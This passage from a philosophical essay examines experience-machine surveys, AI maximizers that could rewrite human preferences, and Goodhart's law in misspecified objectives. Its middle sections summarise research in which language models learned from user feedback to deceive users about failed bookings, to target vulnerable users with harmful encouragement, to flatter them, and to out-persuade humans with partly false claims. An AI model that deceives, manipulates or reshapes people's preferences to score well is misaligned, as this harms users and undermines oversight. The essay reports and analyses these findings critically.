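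For that reason, the pill is a poor test of whether people value reality, but it resembles proposals for raising people's ordinary mood, such as Pearce's. A person who takes it can keep her friends and her work. Nearly half still refused it, which suggests that people also object to pleasure that has little to do with what is happening in their lives. But some may have worried about side effects or addiction, as they would with any drug.

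Economists have used smaller deceptions to study the value of reality. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino and Lukas Bolte had participants choose for another person whose beliefs differ from the facts. For example, suppose you can leave a collector with a genuine manuscript, or replace it with a copy he will never detect and give him some money. If you think only his beliefs affect his welfare, you should choose the copy and the money. In the experiment, 42 percent of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22 percent as entirely dependent on beliefs, and 29 percent as dependent on both beliefs and facts.

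About 71 percent gave the facts some weight even when the other person would never learn them. That supports preference theories and objective-list theories over the view that only experience counts. The scenario also avoids most of the science fiction, so readers are less likely to misimagine it. But a small deception is very different from a lifetime of bliss. Participants may also have chosen the facts because they morally object to taking part in a deception, not because of a judgment about welfare.

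The surveys of the machine form a pattern when one arranges them by the share who chose it.

| What reality offered instead | Survey | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| An equally happy life, for Boris | Rowland | 10% |
| One's present life | Weijers, students | 16% |
| One's present life, in a shorter story | Hindriks and Douven | 29% |
| One's present life, after trying the machine | Weijers, online workers | 42% |
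| A new life as a rich artist in Monaco | De Brigard | 50% |
| A much less enjoyable life, for Boris | Weijers, students | 55% |
| A new life unlike the old one | De Brigard | 59% |
| A life without family and friends | Weijers, online workers | 68% |
| A new life that starts from nothing | Smith | 71% |
| Life in a maximum-security prison | De Brigard | 87% |

Fewer people choose reality when it is lonely, unfamiliar or unpleasant. We would expect this if people want pleasure, contact with reality and the company of those they know, and will trade some of one for enough of another. A preference for the status quo probably adds to the effect. The surveys' samples and wordings differ too much to estimate the rate at which people would trade pleasure for reality.

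Weijers lists 28 scholars who treated the experience machine as a decisive argument against hedonism. The surveys give Nozick's critics a good case against doing so, since many people would accept the machine on favourable terms. But hedonists can't claim the results as support either, because a substantial minority still chooses the less pleasant life even in versions designed to favour the machine.

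### Whether philosophers do better

One response to these surveys is that untrained people's judgments are poor evidence. Professional philosophers have practice in keeping to the terms of a thought experiment, so perhaps we should rely on their judgments instead.

Guido Löhr tested this idea in 2018 by giving several versions of the machine to philosophers and laypeople. Both groups answered inconsistently across versions, and philosophers were only slightly more consistent. Philosophers were also no better at accepting the stipulations. Among those who chose reality, 46 percent of philosophers and 39 percent of laypeople gave reasons that failed to follow the story. One philosopher wrote "I cannot ignore my husband and son", though the question was about the respondent's own welfare.

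Some of the inconsistency may not be a mistake. Someone may refuse the machine for herself but recommend it to a stranger because she is attached to her own life and knows nothing about his. If she believes that welfare depends on what a person wants, she should be cautious about assuming that he wants what she does. Her answers conflict only if she thinks the two lives are alike in every way that affects welfare.

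Training in philosophy may also introduce a bias. Textbooks have presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism for decades, so a philosopher who refuses to plug in may be recalling what she learned as a student. Weijers found no significant difference between his philosophy and marketing students, but they were first-year students with little training.

The 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers included the question "Experience machine (would you enter?)". In a blog post, Carrier complains that respondents may have had different versions of the story in mind, which would make the answers hard to interpret. The question is also about what a philosopher would do. She might refuse because of her children and still think that life in the machine would be best for her, so even a unanimous "no" would not show that philosophers reject hedonism.

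### Pleasure and nothing else

In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) makes the more basic criticism that Nozick's machine offers much more than pleasure, because users can spend their lives pursuing truth, beauty or philosophy in it. People who accept may want these things rather than the pleasure. If someone plugs in to study mathematics for a lifetime, the surveys count her answer as support for hedonism, even if she would hate the prospect of an electrode that only made her feel good. So even a majority in favour of a modified machine would not show that most people are open to hedonism.

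Her alternative, the machine that gives every sentient being a constant high and no virtual world, removes everything except pleasure. She takes its widespread rejection as evidence that Nozick was right to assume most people are not satisfied with hedonism.

This is the closest any of these surveys comes to the wired world that worries critics of utilitarianism. A hedonistic utilitarian loses her usual reason for staying out of the machine, because nobody is left outside to persuade. If pleasure is the only good and the constant high is the greatest total pleasure available, she must call this future the best one.

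Moral judgments are also better evidence here than in the other surveys. In Nozick's case, a respondent who thinks that plugging in would be selfish has not answered the question about her own welfare. But a utilitarian claims that the universal machine would make the *world* as good as it can be, so a respondent who thinks it would be a bad world directly contradicts that claim. Her reaction counts against premise 1 or premise 2 of the critic's argument, or both, unless some mistake explains it.

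A hedonist can reply that respondents who reject the future may still believe that each life in it is excellent for the person who lives it, and object only to a world in which nobody achieves anything. They would then agree with hedonism about welfare but disagree with utilitarians about whether welfare is all that makes a world good. To separate these opinions, researchers would have to ask respondents how good the lives are as well as how good the future is.

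Inglis's result also gives less support to Nozick than she suggests. Her machine takes away not only real friends and achievements but all *experience* of friendship and achievement. A follower of Mill who would enter Nozick's machine can reject this one because it offers only lower pleasures. The respondents' verdict therefore counts against simple hedonism, which holds that only the amount of pleasure matters, but it does not show that they value contact with reality.

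Respondents may also have imagined problems that a perfect pleasure machine would not cause, such as boredom or the craving and damage of drug addiction. Weijers's work suggests that some people will still think about these problems even when the scenario rules them out.

Status quo bias is a further difficulty, and it could be stronger here than anywhere else. Replacing our world with Inglis's future is a larger change than moving one person into a tank, because everything people are used to disappears at once. Asking whether a future is good, instead of "would you enter?", may weaken people's attachment to their own lives, but it doesn't remove their attachment to the human way of life in general.

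Even so, the hedonist shouldn't expect the bias to explain everything. In the Boris scenario, 45 percent of respondents still favoured the less pleasant life after the status quo was removed and they were choosing for someone else. The machine in that scenario supplied adventures, difficult goals and apparent friends. A machine that supplies none of these has less to offer anyone who isn't already a hedonist, so careful wording alone is unlikely to make it popular.

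### Testing imposed bliss and hedonium

Most of the surveys concern a private choice, either the respondent's own or a stranger's. They don't involve an agent that wires people who never asked for it or replaces people with new minds. Inglis's future includes everyone, but a world in which existing beings live on pleasure machines is still different from one that a maximizer has filled with hedonium.

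A survey could test whether status quo bias explains the reaction to Inglis's machine by reversing the scenario for half the respondents. One half would read about a world like ours whose inhabitants could all move to constant bliss. The other half would read about a world whose inhabitants have always lived in constant bliss and could all move to lives like ours, which have less pleasure but include friends, knowledge and work. If status quo bias explains the reaction, both groups should prefer to leave things as they are, but if people value more than pleasure, both should prefer the lives like ours.

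The reversal also tests Smith's explanation, that attachment to existing relationships makes people choose to stay on the machine. In De Brigard's story, a person who leaves the machine loses her friends, but someone who has only ever felt a constant high has no friends to lose. If respondents would still keep her on the machine, attachment to existing relationships can't be the reason.

Such a survey should vary one feature at a time. *More than a feeling*, a study of people's judgments about animal welfare, is a useful model. Each of its 502 participants read one of four descriptions of a chimpanzee. She felt either good or bad, and her life was either natural and healthy or unnatural and unhealthy. Comparing the four groups shows how much an animal's circumstances matter to people when her feelings stay the same, and how much her feelings matter when her circumstances stay the same.

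A survey on imposed bliss could combine the source of the pleasure with consent in the same way. In half the stories, everyone would have asked to go on the machine, and in the other half, an agent would connect them without asking.

Researchers should word their questions as carefully as their scenarios. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, suggests that the existing scenarios do not elicit judgments about what is good for a person at all. Surveys should therefore ask separately whether the lives are good for those who live them, whether the world is better, and whether anyone may bring it about. They should let respondents answer that two lives are equally good. They should also vary how much pleasure people would have to give up, since that is the only way to learn how much the other goods are worth to them.

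Testing intuitions about hedonium requires a different scenario, since respondents who imagine it replacing humanity may be reacting to everyone's death. Suppose instead that a distant galaxy is empty and will never affect anyone here. An agent can leave it empty, fill it with people like us, or fill it with the same number of minds that feel only bliss. A simple hedonist should rank the blissful minds first. Someone who gives bliss some value, but less than a varied life, should rank them second. Someone who thinks bliss alone has no value should consider a galaxy of blissful minds no better than an empty one.

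Respondents in the middle group could then say how many blissful minds would be better than one ordinary person, or say that no number would be. Their answers would show whether people object to hedonium itself or only to getting too little of it in exchange for an ordinary person. No survey about a private machine can show this.

If people prefer ordinary lives whichever world they start from, status quo bias is not the cause. But the hedonist could still attribute the preference to the conditioning that Silverstein describes, which would produce it in either case.

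## Can the maximizer change the preferences and judgments it is scored by?

Three of the replies depend on people's preferences or judgments. A preference theorist counts what people want, Mill counts what experienced judges choose, and a hedonist who calls the common reaction a bias expects people to lose it on reflection. Surveys record what people think before a powerful agent has tried to change their minds. An agent that can change these preferences and judgments can score well without having served the people it started with.

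### Why a desire maximizer would rewrite desires

Muehlhauser and Helm consider a machine that maximizes the satisfaction of human desires. They think the machine would probably do better by rewiring people to be fully satisfied lying quietly on the ground than by building a planet-wide utopia for the desires people have now.

People's preferences are often incoherent. If someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, she would prefer another option to whichever one the machine provides. More power over the outside world doesn't help the machine satisfy her, but changing her preferences does.

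Preferences also conflict. If two sisters each want to be the sole owner of the family house, the machine can satisfy only one of them. If it rewires the other to want a patch of floor instead, both can have everything they want. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that the machine might give everyone desires that are this easy to satisfy. They quote the philosopher David Chalmers's warning about an AI that "ensures that our values are fulfilled by changing our values".

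Neither reason leads directly to people lying on the ground. A good mediator also resolves conflicts by changing what people want, and a coherent, peaceful set of desires could still include friendship and hard work. A maximizer makes people want to lie on the ground because that desire takes so few resources to satisfy.

If a preference-satisfying machine rewires everybody to want to lie on the ground, which nobody wanted before, the new preference counts like any other under the general definition of a preference that Oesterheld recommends. His assurance, in his essay for Reducing Suffering, that such a machine won't do what nobody wants therefore doesn't protect against the rewiring.

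### Rosa's wishes

Suppose Rosa wants to restore an old boat, end a quarrel with her sister and be rid of her back pain. These wishes have a total strength of 100. If the machine leaves her alone, wishes with a total strength of 30 will come true. If it uses 80 units of resources to help her, that total will rise only to 60, because her sister won't make up. Or it could use 5 units to rewire her so that she wants only to lie on a warm floor, with a strength of 100. That wish would be fully satisfied. The rewiring would also happen to cure her back pain, which would satisfy 10 of the original 100.

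| Scored by | Leave her alone | Serve her wishes | Replace her wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wishes she had before | 30 | 60 | 10 |
| The wishes she has afterwards | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Both, added together | 60 | 120 | 110 |

Her wishes change only in the last column, so in the other two she gives the same score before and after. Serving her scores higher by her earlier wishes, and rewiring her scores higher by her later ones. When the scores are added, serving her has a slightly higher total. Rewiring would have the higher total if the machine could satisfy less than 55 of her old wishes, or if it gave the new wish a strength above 110. The machine decides how strong to make the new wish.

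The sum is even less reliable when the options use different amounts of resources. Helping Rosa takes 80 units, which is enough to rewire sixteen people like her. If the machine helps Rosa and leaves the other fifteen alone, the combined score is 120 + 15 × 60 = 1,020. If it rewires all sixteen, the score is 16 × 110 = 1,760. But judged by the wishes they had before any rewiring, rewiring all sixteen scores only 160, while helping Rosa scores 510.

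The debit view, on which satisfying a wish only cancels a debt, also leaves the question open. If Rosa's old wishes still count after she has lost them, rewiring her leaves a debit of 90, while serving her leaves 40. But if a wish counts only while somebody has it, rewiring her leaves no debit, so the view favors rewiring even though it was meant to protect people from being replaced.

One might object that the machine has in effect killed Rosa and put somebody else in her body. Her case would then resemble Maria's, and a preference utilitarian could give the same reply as in the case of killing Maria to make the lamp minds. This objection is plausible if the machine replaces every wish at once, but much less so if it changes one wish a year, as ordinary life often does.

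### Manufactured judges

An agent can defeat Mill's test by adding judges. Suppose 90 of 100 people who have experienced both Haydn's pleasures and the oyster's prefer Haydn's. The agent makes 200 new people, gives them both experiences, and arranges for them to prefer the oyster's. Now 210 of 300 judges, or 70 percent, favour the oyster. The agent can leave the newcomers' capacity for higher pleasures intact and change only which pleasure they prefer, so Mill could not disqualify them for having lost that capacity.

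On Crisp's reading, the judges' preference is only evidence of which pleasure is better, so the new judges don't make the oyster's pleasure better by preferring it. This preserves Mill's claim about value but undermines his test. Mill said we have no other way to compare pleasures, but he would now need a reason for trusting some judges over others that doesn't depend on what judges prefer.

The hedonist who debunks our horror at the blissful world has a similar problem. An agent could remove the horror by repeating her arguments until people gave in, or by operating on whatever part of the brain produces it. Everyone would then accept the world she recommends, but by her own standard their acceptance wouldn't be evidence for hedonism, because the agent would have produced it whether or not hedonism is true. This doesn't refute her theory or her arguments for it.

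### A formal model of influence

Machine learning researchers have studied a less drastic version of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward, and designers normally assume that the rule for scoring its actions stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the score depends on a person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the program's actions can change that state.

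In their simplest example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now score this at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at +100. Doing nothing scores 0, while showing him the theories at every step totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that maximizes the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

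Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two cognitive states in which the change is irreversible. If a person, once changed, would give a higher average score per step than the system could ever get from her unchanged, then over a long enough period every policy that maximizes the total score will change her. Any score lost in making the change is lost only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

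Making a system plan only one step ahead doesn't prevent all influence on users, because some influence raises the system's score immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a shortsighted system chooses it when a more farsighted one may not.

The model can't show that converting Bob is wrong. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers also fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. For example, a boy might hate his first piano lesson and love the later ones. To distinguish him from Bob, we need to know something about the change besides how each of them scores things before and after it.

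### What systems learn from approval

These results describe the best strategy in theory, which a real system might never find. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether one would. They repeatedly retrained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The model learned to encourage harmful habits, such as taking drugs, when users wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip.

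In the drug-taking scenario and others like it, Williams and colleagues then made most users reward sound advice. Even when only 2 percent rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users from hints in their background and gave them that encouragement, while behaving properly with everyone else. Ordinary safety training barely reduced the harm, though it improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

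The simulated users in the 2 percent were designed to be gullible, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The model also didn't need to give anyone new desires to get approval. It indulged a wish the user already had, or deceived her about whether she had a ticket. A preference theorist can easily condemn the false booking, since the traveller wanted a real one, but has a harder time condemning a system that changes what the traveller wants.

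In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, looking for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgments with the assistant's, or lead her to act against her values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

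In a separate sample of over 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, users who had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values often regretted it and gave ratings well below average. Users who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, so disapproval is a useful warning only if the person can still see that something went wrong.

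Sharma and colleagues can't say how the same users would have rated a different reply. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) make a controlled comparison in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Sycophancy is a system's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. Cheng and colleagues found that, across eleven leading models, AI answers endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also tested the models on posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51 percent of these cases.

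They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more critical one. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more "in the right" and were about 10 percent less willing to make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher.

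The experiment compares two kinds of reply, so part of the gap may come from the critical model lowering people's confidence. Either way, one conversation affected both how people morally judged their own conduct and what they thought of the adviser. If developers train a system on such opinions, they also reward it for changing people's moral judgment.

### How far a conversation can move people

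A system that tries to persuade people can have a larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted ratings by 8.3 points more than a chat about something else did, and the AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

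Coaching the debaters with the system that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap closed when the researchers limited the system to a person's writing speed and length. Its advantage seems to have come from the volume of its claims, since it normally made about 37 checkable claims per conversation but only about 12 under these limits. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

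The effect extended to donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI system increased the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence.

These are shifts of opinion about a policy or a small gift, and most of the effect was temporary. When 2,782 participants rated the policies again five to ten months later, the systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues found no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can make a person want only a simple pleasure, such as lying on a warm floor. But false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, which is a reason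 not to treat agreement after a long discussion as a sign that the arguments were good.

### Counting only the preferences people have now

A designer can stop the machine from gaining by giving people new desires if she scores every outcome by the desires people have today. This method, the first row of Rosa's table, rules out rewiring her. Oesterheld notes that most proposals for a general definition of preferences use it this way, as a one-time process for learning ethics from humanity.

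Scoring outcomes by the preferences a person has at the start makes mistakes permanent. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the machine records his preferences, it will keep him one, and will convert him back if he stops believing the theories. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a patient, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It may keep encouraging those patterns even though he would later have come to question them.

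The same happens to a whole society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems that stick to users' past preferences become more misaligned as the users and their surroundings change. A machine whose goal was recorded in a society that approved of slavery would still be defending slavery. Recording preferences again every few years helps only if the machine hasn't influenced the new answers. It wouldn't help with Bob, who would ask for more conspiracy theories.

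Scoring people's lives by a fixed set of preferences doesn't guarantee that the machine won't change their desires. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it if he became one. A machine that scores his life by his present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even after he wants to stop.

### Asking for consent

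A more flexible rule would let the machine change a person's desires if she agrees. This blocks the rewiring of Rosa, who would refuse, and permits piano lessons for an adult who asks for them. It doesn't work for children, who can't give informed consent to an education because they need the education to understand what they are agreeing to. Adults have a milder form of this problem whenever a change would affect what they care about.

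The machine could also get Rosa's consent in a hundred small steps. It first asks whether she would like to enjoy resting a little more, and she sees no harm in that. Each step makes her slightly fonder of the floor and slightly less interested in the boat, so the next request seems as reasonable as the last. She agrees to every change and ends up with preferences she would have refused at the start. If the machine is also more persuasive than a champion debater, her agreement to any one step is weak evidence that she would have agreed without the pressure.

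One way to block such sequences is to consult every version of the person about the whole course of action. Carroll and colleagues propose a rule like this, which they call unambiguous desirability. It permits a policy only if the policy scores at least as high as doing nothing under every preference the person could come to have. The rule forbids the rewiring because, by Rosa's present wishes, it scores 10 and doing nothing scores 30.

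But the rule may also stop the machine from helping her. Rosa could come to want only the warm floor, so the rule counts that preference too. Suppose that, by that preference, her ordinary life scores 20, because she sometimes lies down, and her life with the machine's help scores 5, because she is always busy with the boat. The rule then forbids the help, and the machine may do nothing. Carroll and colleagues admit that the rule is often this conservative. Oddly, it also restricts very capable machines the most, because the more ways a machine has of changing people, the more possible versions of them can object to its help.

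### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they want. Parfit's addict regrets his craving, and many students want to learn to like difficult books. A machine that respected these higher-order preferences could help the students but would have to leave Rosa's love of boats alone. This seems closer to what people care about than keeping their desires fixed or getting their consent to change them, and Carroll and colleagues suggest it as an extension of their model.

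Appealing to higher-order preferences does not settle which of them counts when they change. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order a burger. She may have lost her resolve, or she may have decided that the diet was making her miserable. Adding a further level of preference does not solve the problem, because a machine that can change her desire for a burger can also change her preferences about that desire.

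*Constructive Alignment* (2026) describes a preference of this kind that limits the amount of influence rather than its direction. It caps how far the preferences a person develops with the system can differ from those they would have developed under a baseline, and how fast that difference can grow. Suppose Rosa's hundred steps each shift her preferences by one point. A speed limit of one point per step would allow them all, but a total limit of ten would stop the machine after the tenth.

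A cap on how far the maximizer can move a person's preferences makes the worst outcomes less likely without requiring anyone to decide which changes are good. So it treats learning to read and becoming addicted alike if they move her preferences equally far. Somebody also has to choose the baseline for measuring the change, which is difficult when other systems are already influencing her.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in preferences and judgments, which a system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. A change seems legitimate if it comes from thinking over all the information, so one has to find out what caused it. Examining causes is better than comparing scores, and it explains why the boy at the piano differs from Bob. But it requires a standard for good reasoning that the machine can't satisfy just by making people feel that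 they have reasoned well.

Idealized preferences are meant to supply such a standard, since an agent can't influence the judgment of a purely hypothetical person. But the agent can still choose which version of a person to idealize. A fully informed version of the old Rosa would probably want to finish the boat, while a fully informed version of the rewired Rosa might want only a warmer floor.

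## What happens when an imperfect account of welfare is maximized hard?

Even if a machine never altered anyone's preferences, its designers might have given it a slightly mistaken account of welfare. In a weak agent, a slight mistake does little harm. Suppose a school pays its teachers according to their pupils' test scores. An ordinary teacher explains the subject and drills a few likely questions, so knowledge and scores rise together. A teacher who could try every possible method would find the one that raises scores most, and that method would probably teach pupils nothing except how to pass the test.

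This is an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once somebody relies on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### Noise and unfamiliar territory

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways that optimizing for a measure can fail to achieve the goal behind it. In two of them, an intervention or an opponent breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a machine rewires people to be easily satisfied. The other two require only choosing the options that score highest on the measure, so they affect even a machine that leaves people's preferences alone.

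In *regressional* Goodhart, a measure equals the goal plus a random error, so the candidates with the highest scores tend to have large errors as well as real merit. Suppose merit and error both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and the same spread. A candidate who scores 4 then has an expected merit of 2, and one who scores 8 has an expected merit of 4. Both scores overstate merit, but the higher scorer is still the better choice. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, advises picking the highest score when random error is the only problem. This advice is right for normally distributed errors, but not for all errors.

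*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure outside the range in which it tracked the goal. Tall people are generally better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. A designer might find that activity in certain brain regions rises with people's reported enjoyment of food, music and company. A maximizer would push that activity far beyond anything in her data, where the relationship may be different. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this failure is harder to anticipate than errors caused by noise, because the system's behaviour changes sharply as it becomes more powerful.

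Garrabrant gives a mathematical example in which more searching produces such a change. Suppose pleasure and friendship go together in most possible lives, but there is a limit to how far a life can depart from the average in both combined. Among ten candidates, the life with the most pleasure will probably also be good for friendship. Among trillions, the life with the most pleasure will be at that limit. All of its departure from the average will be in pleasure, so it will have only an average amount of friendship, even though the correlation the designer observed was real.

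### Leaving out something of value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose goal includes only some of them. More of each attribute is better for the person, but each uses limited resources and has a minimum level. They prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute its goal includes, and score higher.

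For example, suppose pleasure and friendship can total at most 100 units, and welfare equals friendship plus ten times the square root of pleasure. Each extra unit of pleasure then adds less welfare than the one before. Friendship can also be negative, meaning that people are enemies, as when a website holds its users' attention by setting them against each other. The robot's goal includes only pleasure.

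| Pleasure | Friendship | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 116 |
| 25 | 75 | 125 |
| 64 | 36 | 116 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 225 | −125 | 25 |
| 400 | −300 | −100 |

In the top row, people start with too little pleasure. A robot that can shift only 21 units does them the most good possible. One that can shift 60 returns them to their starting welfare, and a stronger one leaves them worse off than they began, although all three robots have the same goal.

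The final loss depends on how far friendship can fall. If it can't fall below 75, the robot stops at the best possible outcome despite its faulty goal. If the floor is 0, people lose 16 points compared with the start, and if it is −300, they lose 216.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss is certain to exceed any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually makes it either impossible or unacceptably bad. The second is that an omitted attribute has a low enough minimum value. Diminishing returns or rising costs can ensure that the first condition holds. The second is less likely to hold in the philosophers' examples, because the number of friends a wired person has can't fall below zero. A goal that left out pain would be much more dangerous, because agony can take welfare far below zero.

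The theorem assumes that the omitted attribute has value, so it can't show that hedonism is false. A hedonist can say that an agent which ignores friendship has left out only a means to pleasure. But the theorem makes disputes about objective lists more serious. Hooker argues that important knowledge is good for people, but Fletcher's list leaves it out. If Hooker is right and designers use Fletcher's list, the agent will preserve only as much knowledge as it needs to produce the listed goods.

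The outcome also depends on whether the goods compete. If people need friends in order to be happy, a robot that maximizes pleasure will keep their friendships as a means, but only until it finds a more efficient source of pleasure, such as an electrode. When goods are complements in *value*, as under the multiplication rule for objective lists, a robot that reduces one of them to zero destroys all the welfare.

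Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot could keep every attribute its goal leaves out at its present level, so that any rise in its score is a real gain, but then it has to recognize attributes nobody has told it about. Or the person could regularly give it a new goal, consisting of the attributes that would then benefit her most for the resources they take. In the example, she would stop asking for pleasure once it reached 25. This second remedy works only if the robot wastes nothing, lets her change its goal, and changes the world slowly relative to how often she updates the goal. The last condition gets harder to meet as the robot becomes more powerful.

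### When hard selection still works

Random error in a measure of welfare need not ruin the results of a powerful search. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that much depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error has a heavy tail if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decline. If the error has a light tail and is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, harder selection for high scores can raise true value without limit. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, the score keeps rising, but true value returns to what a random choice would give.

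To see why, suppose a machine is choosing among designs for minds. Half the designs have a welfare of 10 and the other half have a welfare of 0, so a random design has an expected welfare of 5. The machine has only a score for each design, equal to its welfare plus an error, and accepts the design if the score is high enough. In the light-tailed case, the chance of an error of at least *x* is 1/2ˣ, and in the heavy-tailed case it is 1/*x*² for *x* ≥ 1.

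| Lowest score accepted | Expected welfare, light tail | Expected welfare, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 9.99 | 9.92 |
| 20 | 9.99 | 8.00 |
| 110 | 9.99 | 5.48 |
| 1,010 | 9.99 | 5.05 |

To reach the same score as a good design, a worthless design needs an error ten points larger. With the light tail, the larger error is always 1,024 times less likely than the smaller one. With the heavy tail, an error of 1,010 is almost as likely as one of 1,000, so a very high score is evidence of a huge error but almost no evidence that the design is good.

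In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) estimate how selective one can safely be when choosing candidates by an imperfect measure of a goal. If the measure has a correlation of 0.99 with the goal and the error is normal, their rough formula allows selecting the best candidate in about fifty billion. If the error is thick-tailed, they advise against selecting fewer than the top 14 percent at the same correlation, or fewer than the top 49 percent at a correlation of 0.9. An agent that searches through every arrangement of matter is far more selective than these limits allow.

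Selection can't do worse on average than a random choice as long as the error is independent of true value, but it can if the largest errors occur with the worst outcomes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which stricter selection lowers true value without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of true value. Reward counters might be a milder example, since the circuits that can display the biggest numbers may be ones that feel nothing. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) formally defines the law's different strengths without assuming that the error is independent of true value.

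Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models, programs that predict how much people will approve of an answer. Companies use these predictions to train chat systems, and usually penalize a system for moving far from its original behaviour. The penalty fails if the scores have a heavy tail, because the system can behave as before nearly all the time and rarely give an answer with an enormous score. The two models' scores mostly looked light-tailed, which is reassuring. But Kwa and colleagues think that error and true value are probably not independent in practice, and that future sources of reward may have heavier tails.

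Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more pessimistic about agents that pursue a fixed goal defined by outcomes, as a welfare maximizer does. A robot that knows nothing about the world and moves at random falls over, doing neither good nor harm. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, which would probably be much worse for us. They call an outcome catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent produces a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. The answer to a two-option question supplies at most one bit, so even a long survey might not be enough.

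The proof by Marklund and colleagues assumes that most outcomes a powerful agent could bring about are far worse than the present one. This is plausible if people can live only in a narrow range of conditions. They also show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, as in the table of pleasure and friendship. A utilitarian can accept such a limit without giving up the duty to maximize welfare, because a limited agent may produce more welfare than an unlimited one.

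Greater power can make an error in an agent's values less important if the agent also values the right thing. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent that values both its firm's profit and the score from an unauthorized task, with diminishing returns to the score. The agent diverts capacity to the task until the profit lost from diverting another unit would outweigh the value of the added score. Suppose each unit of capacity earns 1 in profit, and the score is worth ten times the natural logarithm of the capacity diverted. The agent diverts 10 units, whether the firm has 100 or 100,000. But if the returns to profit diminished and the returns to the score did not, the agent would divert most of a larger firm's added capacity to the task.

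### Scores without the substance

For several years, researchers have measured the gap between what AI systems are scored on and what their designers want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that training a language model to score well on an imperfect reward model eventually made its answers worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to predict. The paper warned against extrapolating its results to systems that can manipulate the measure, which the models of the time were too weak to do.

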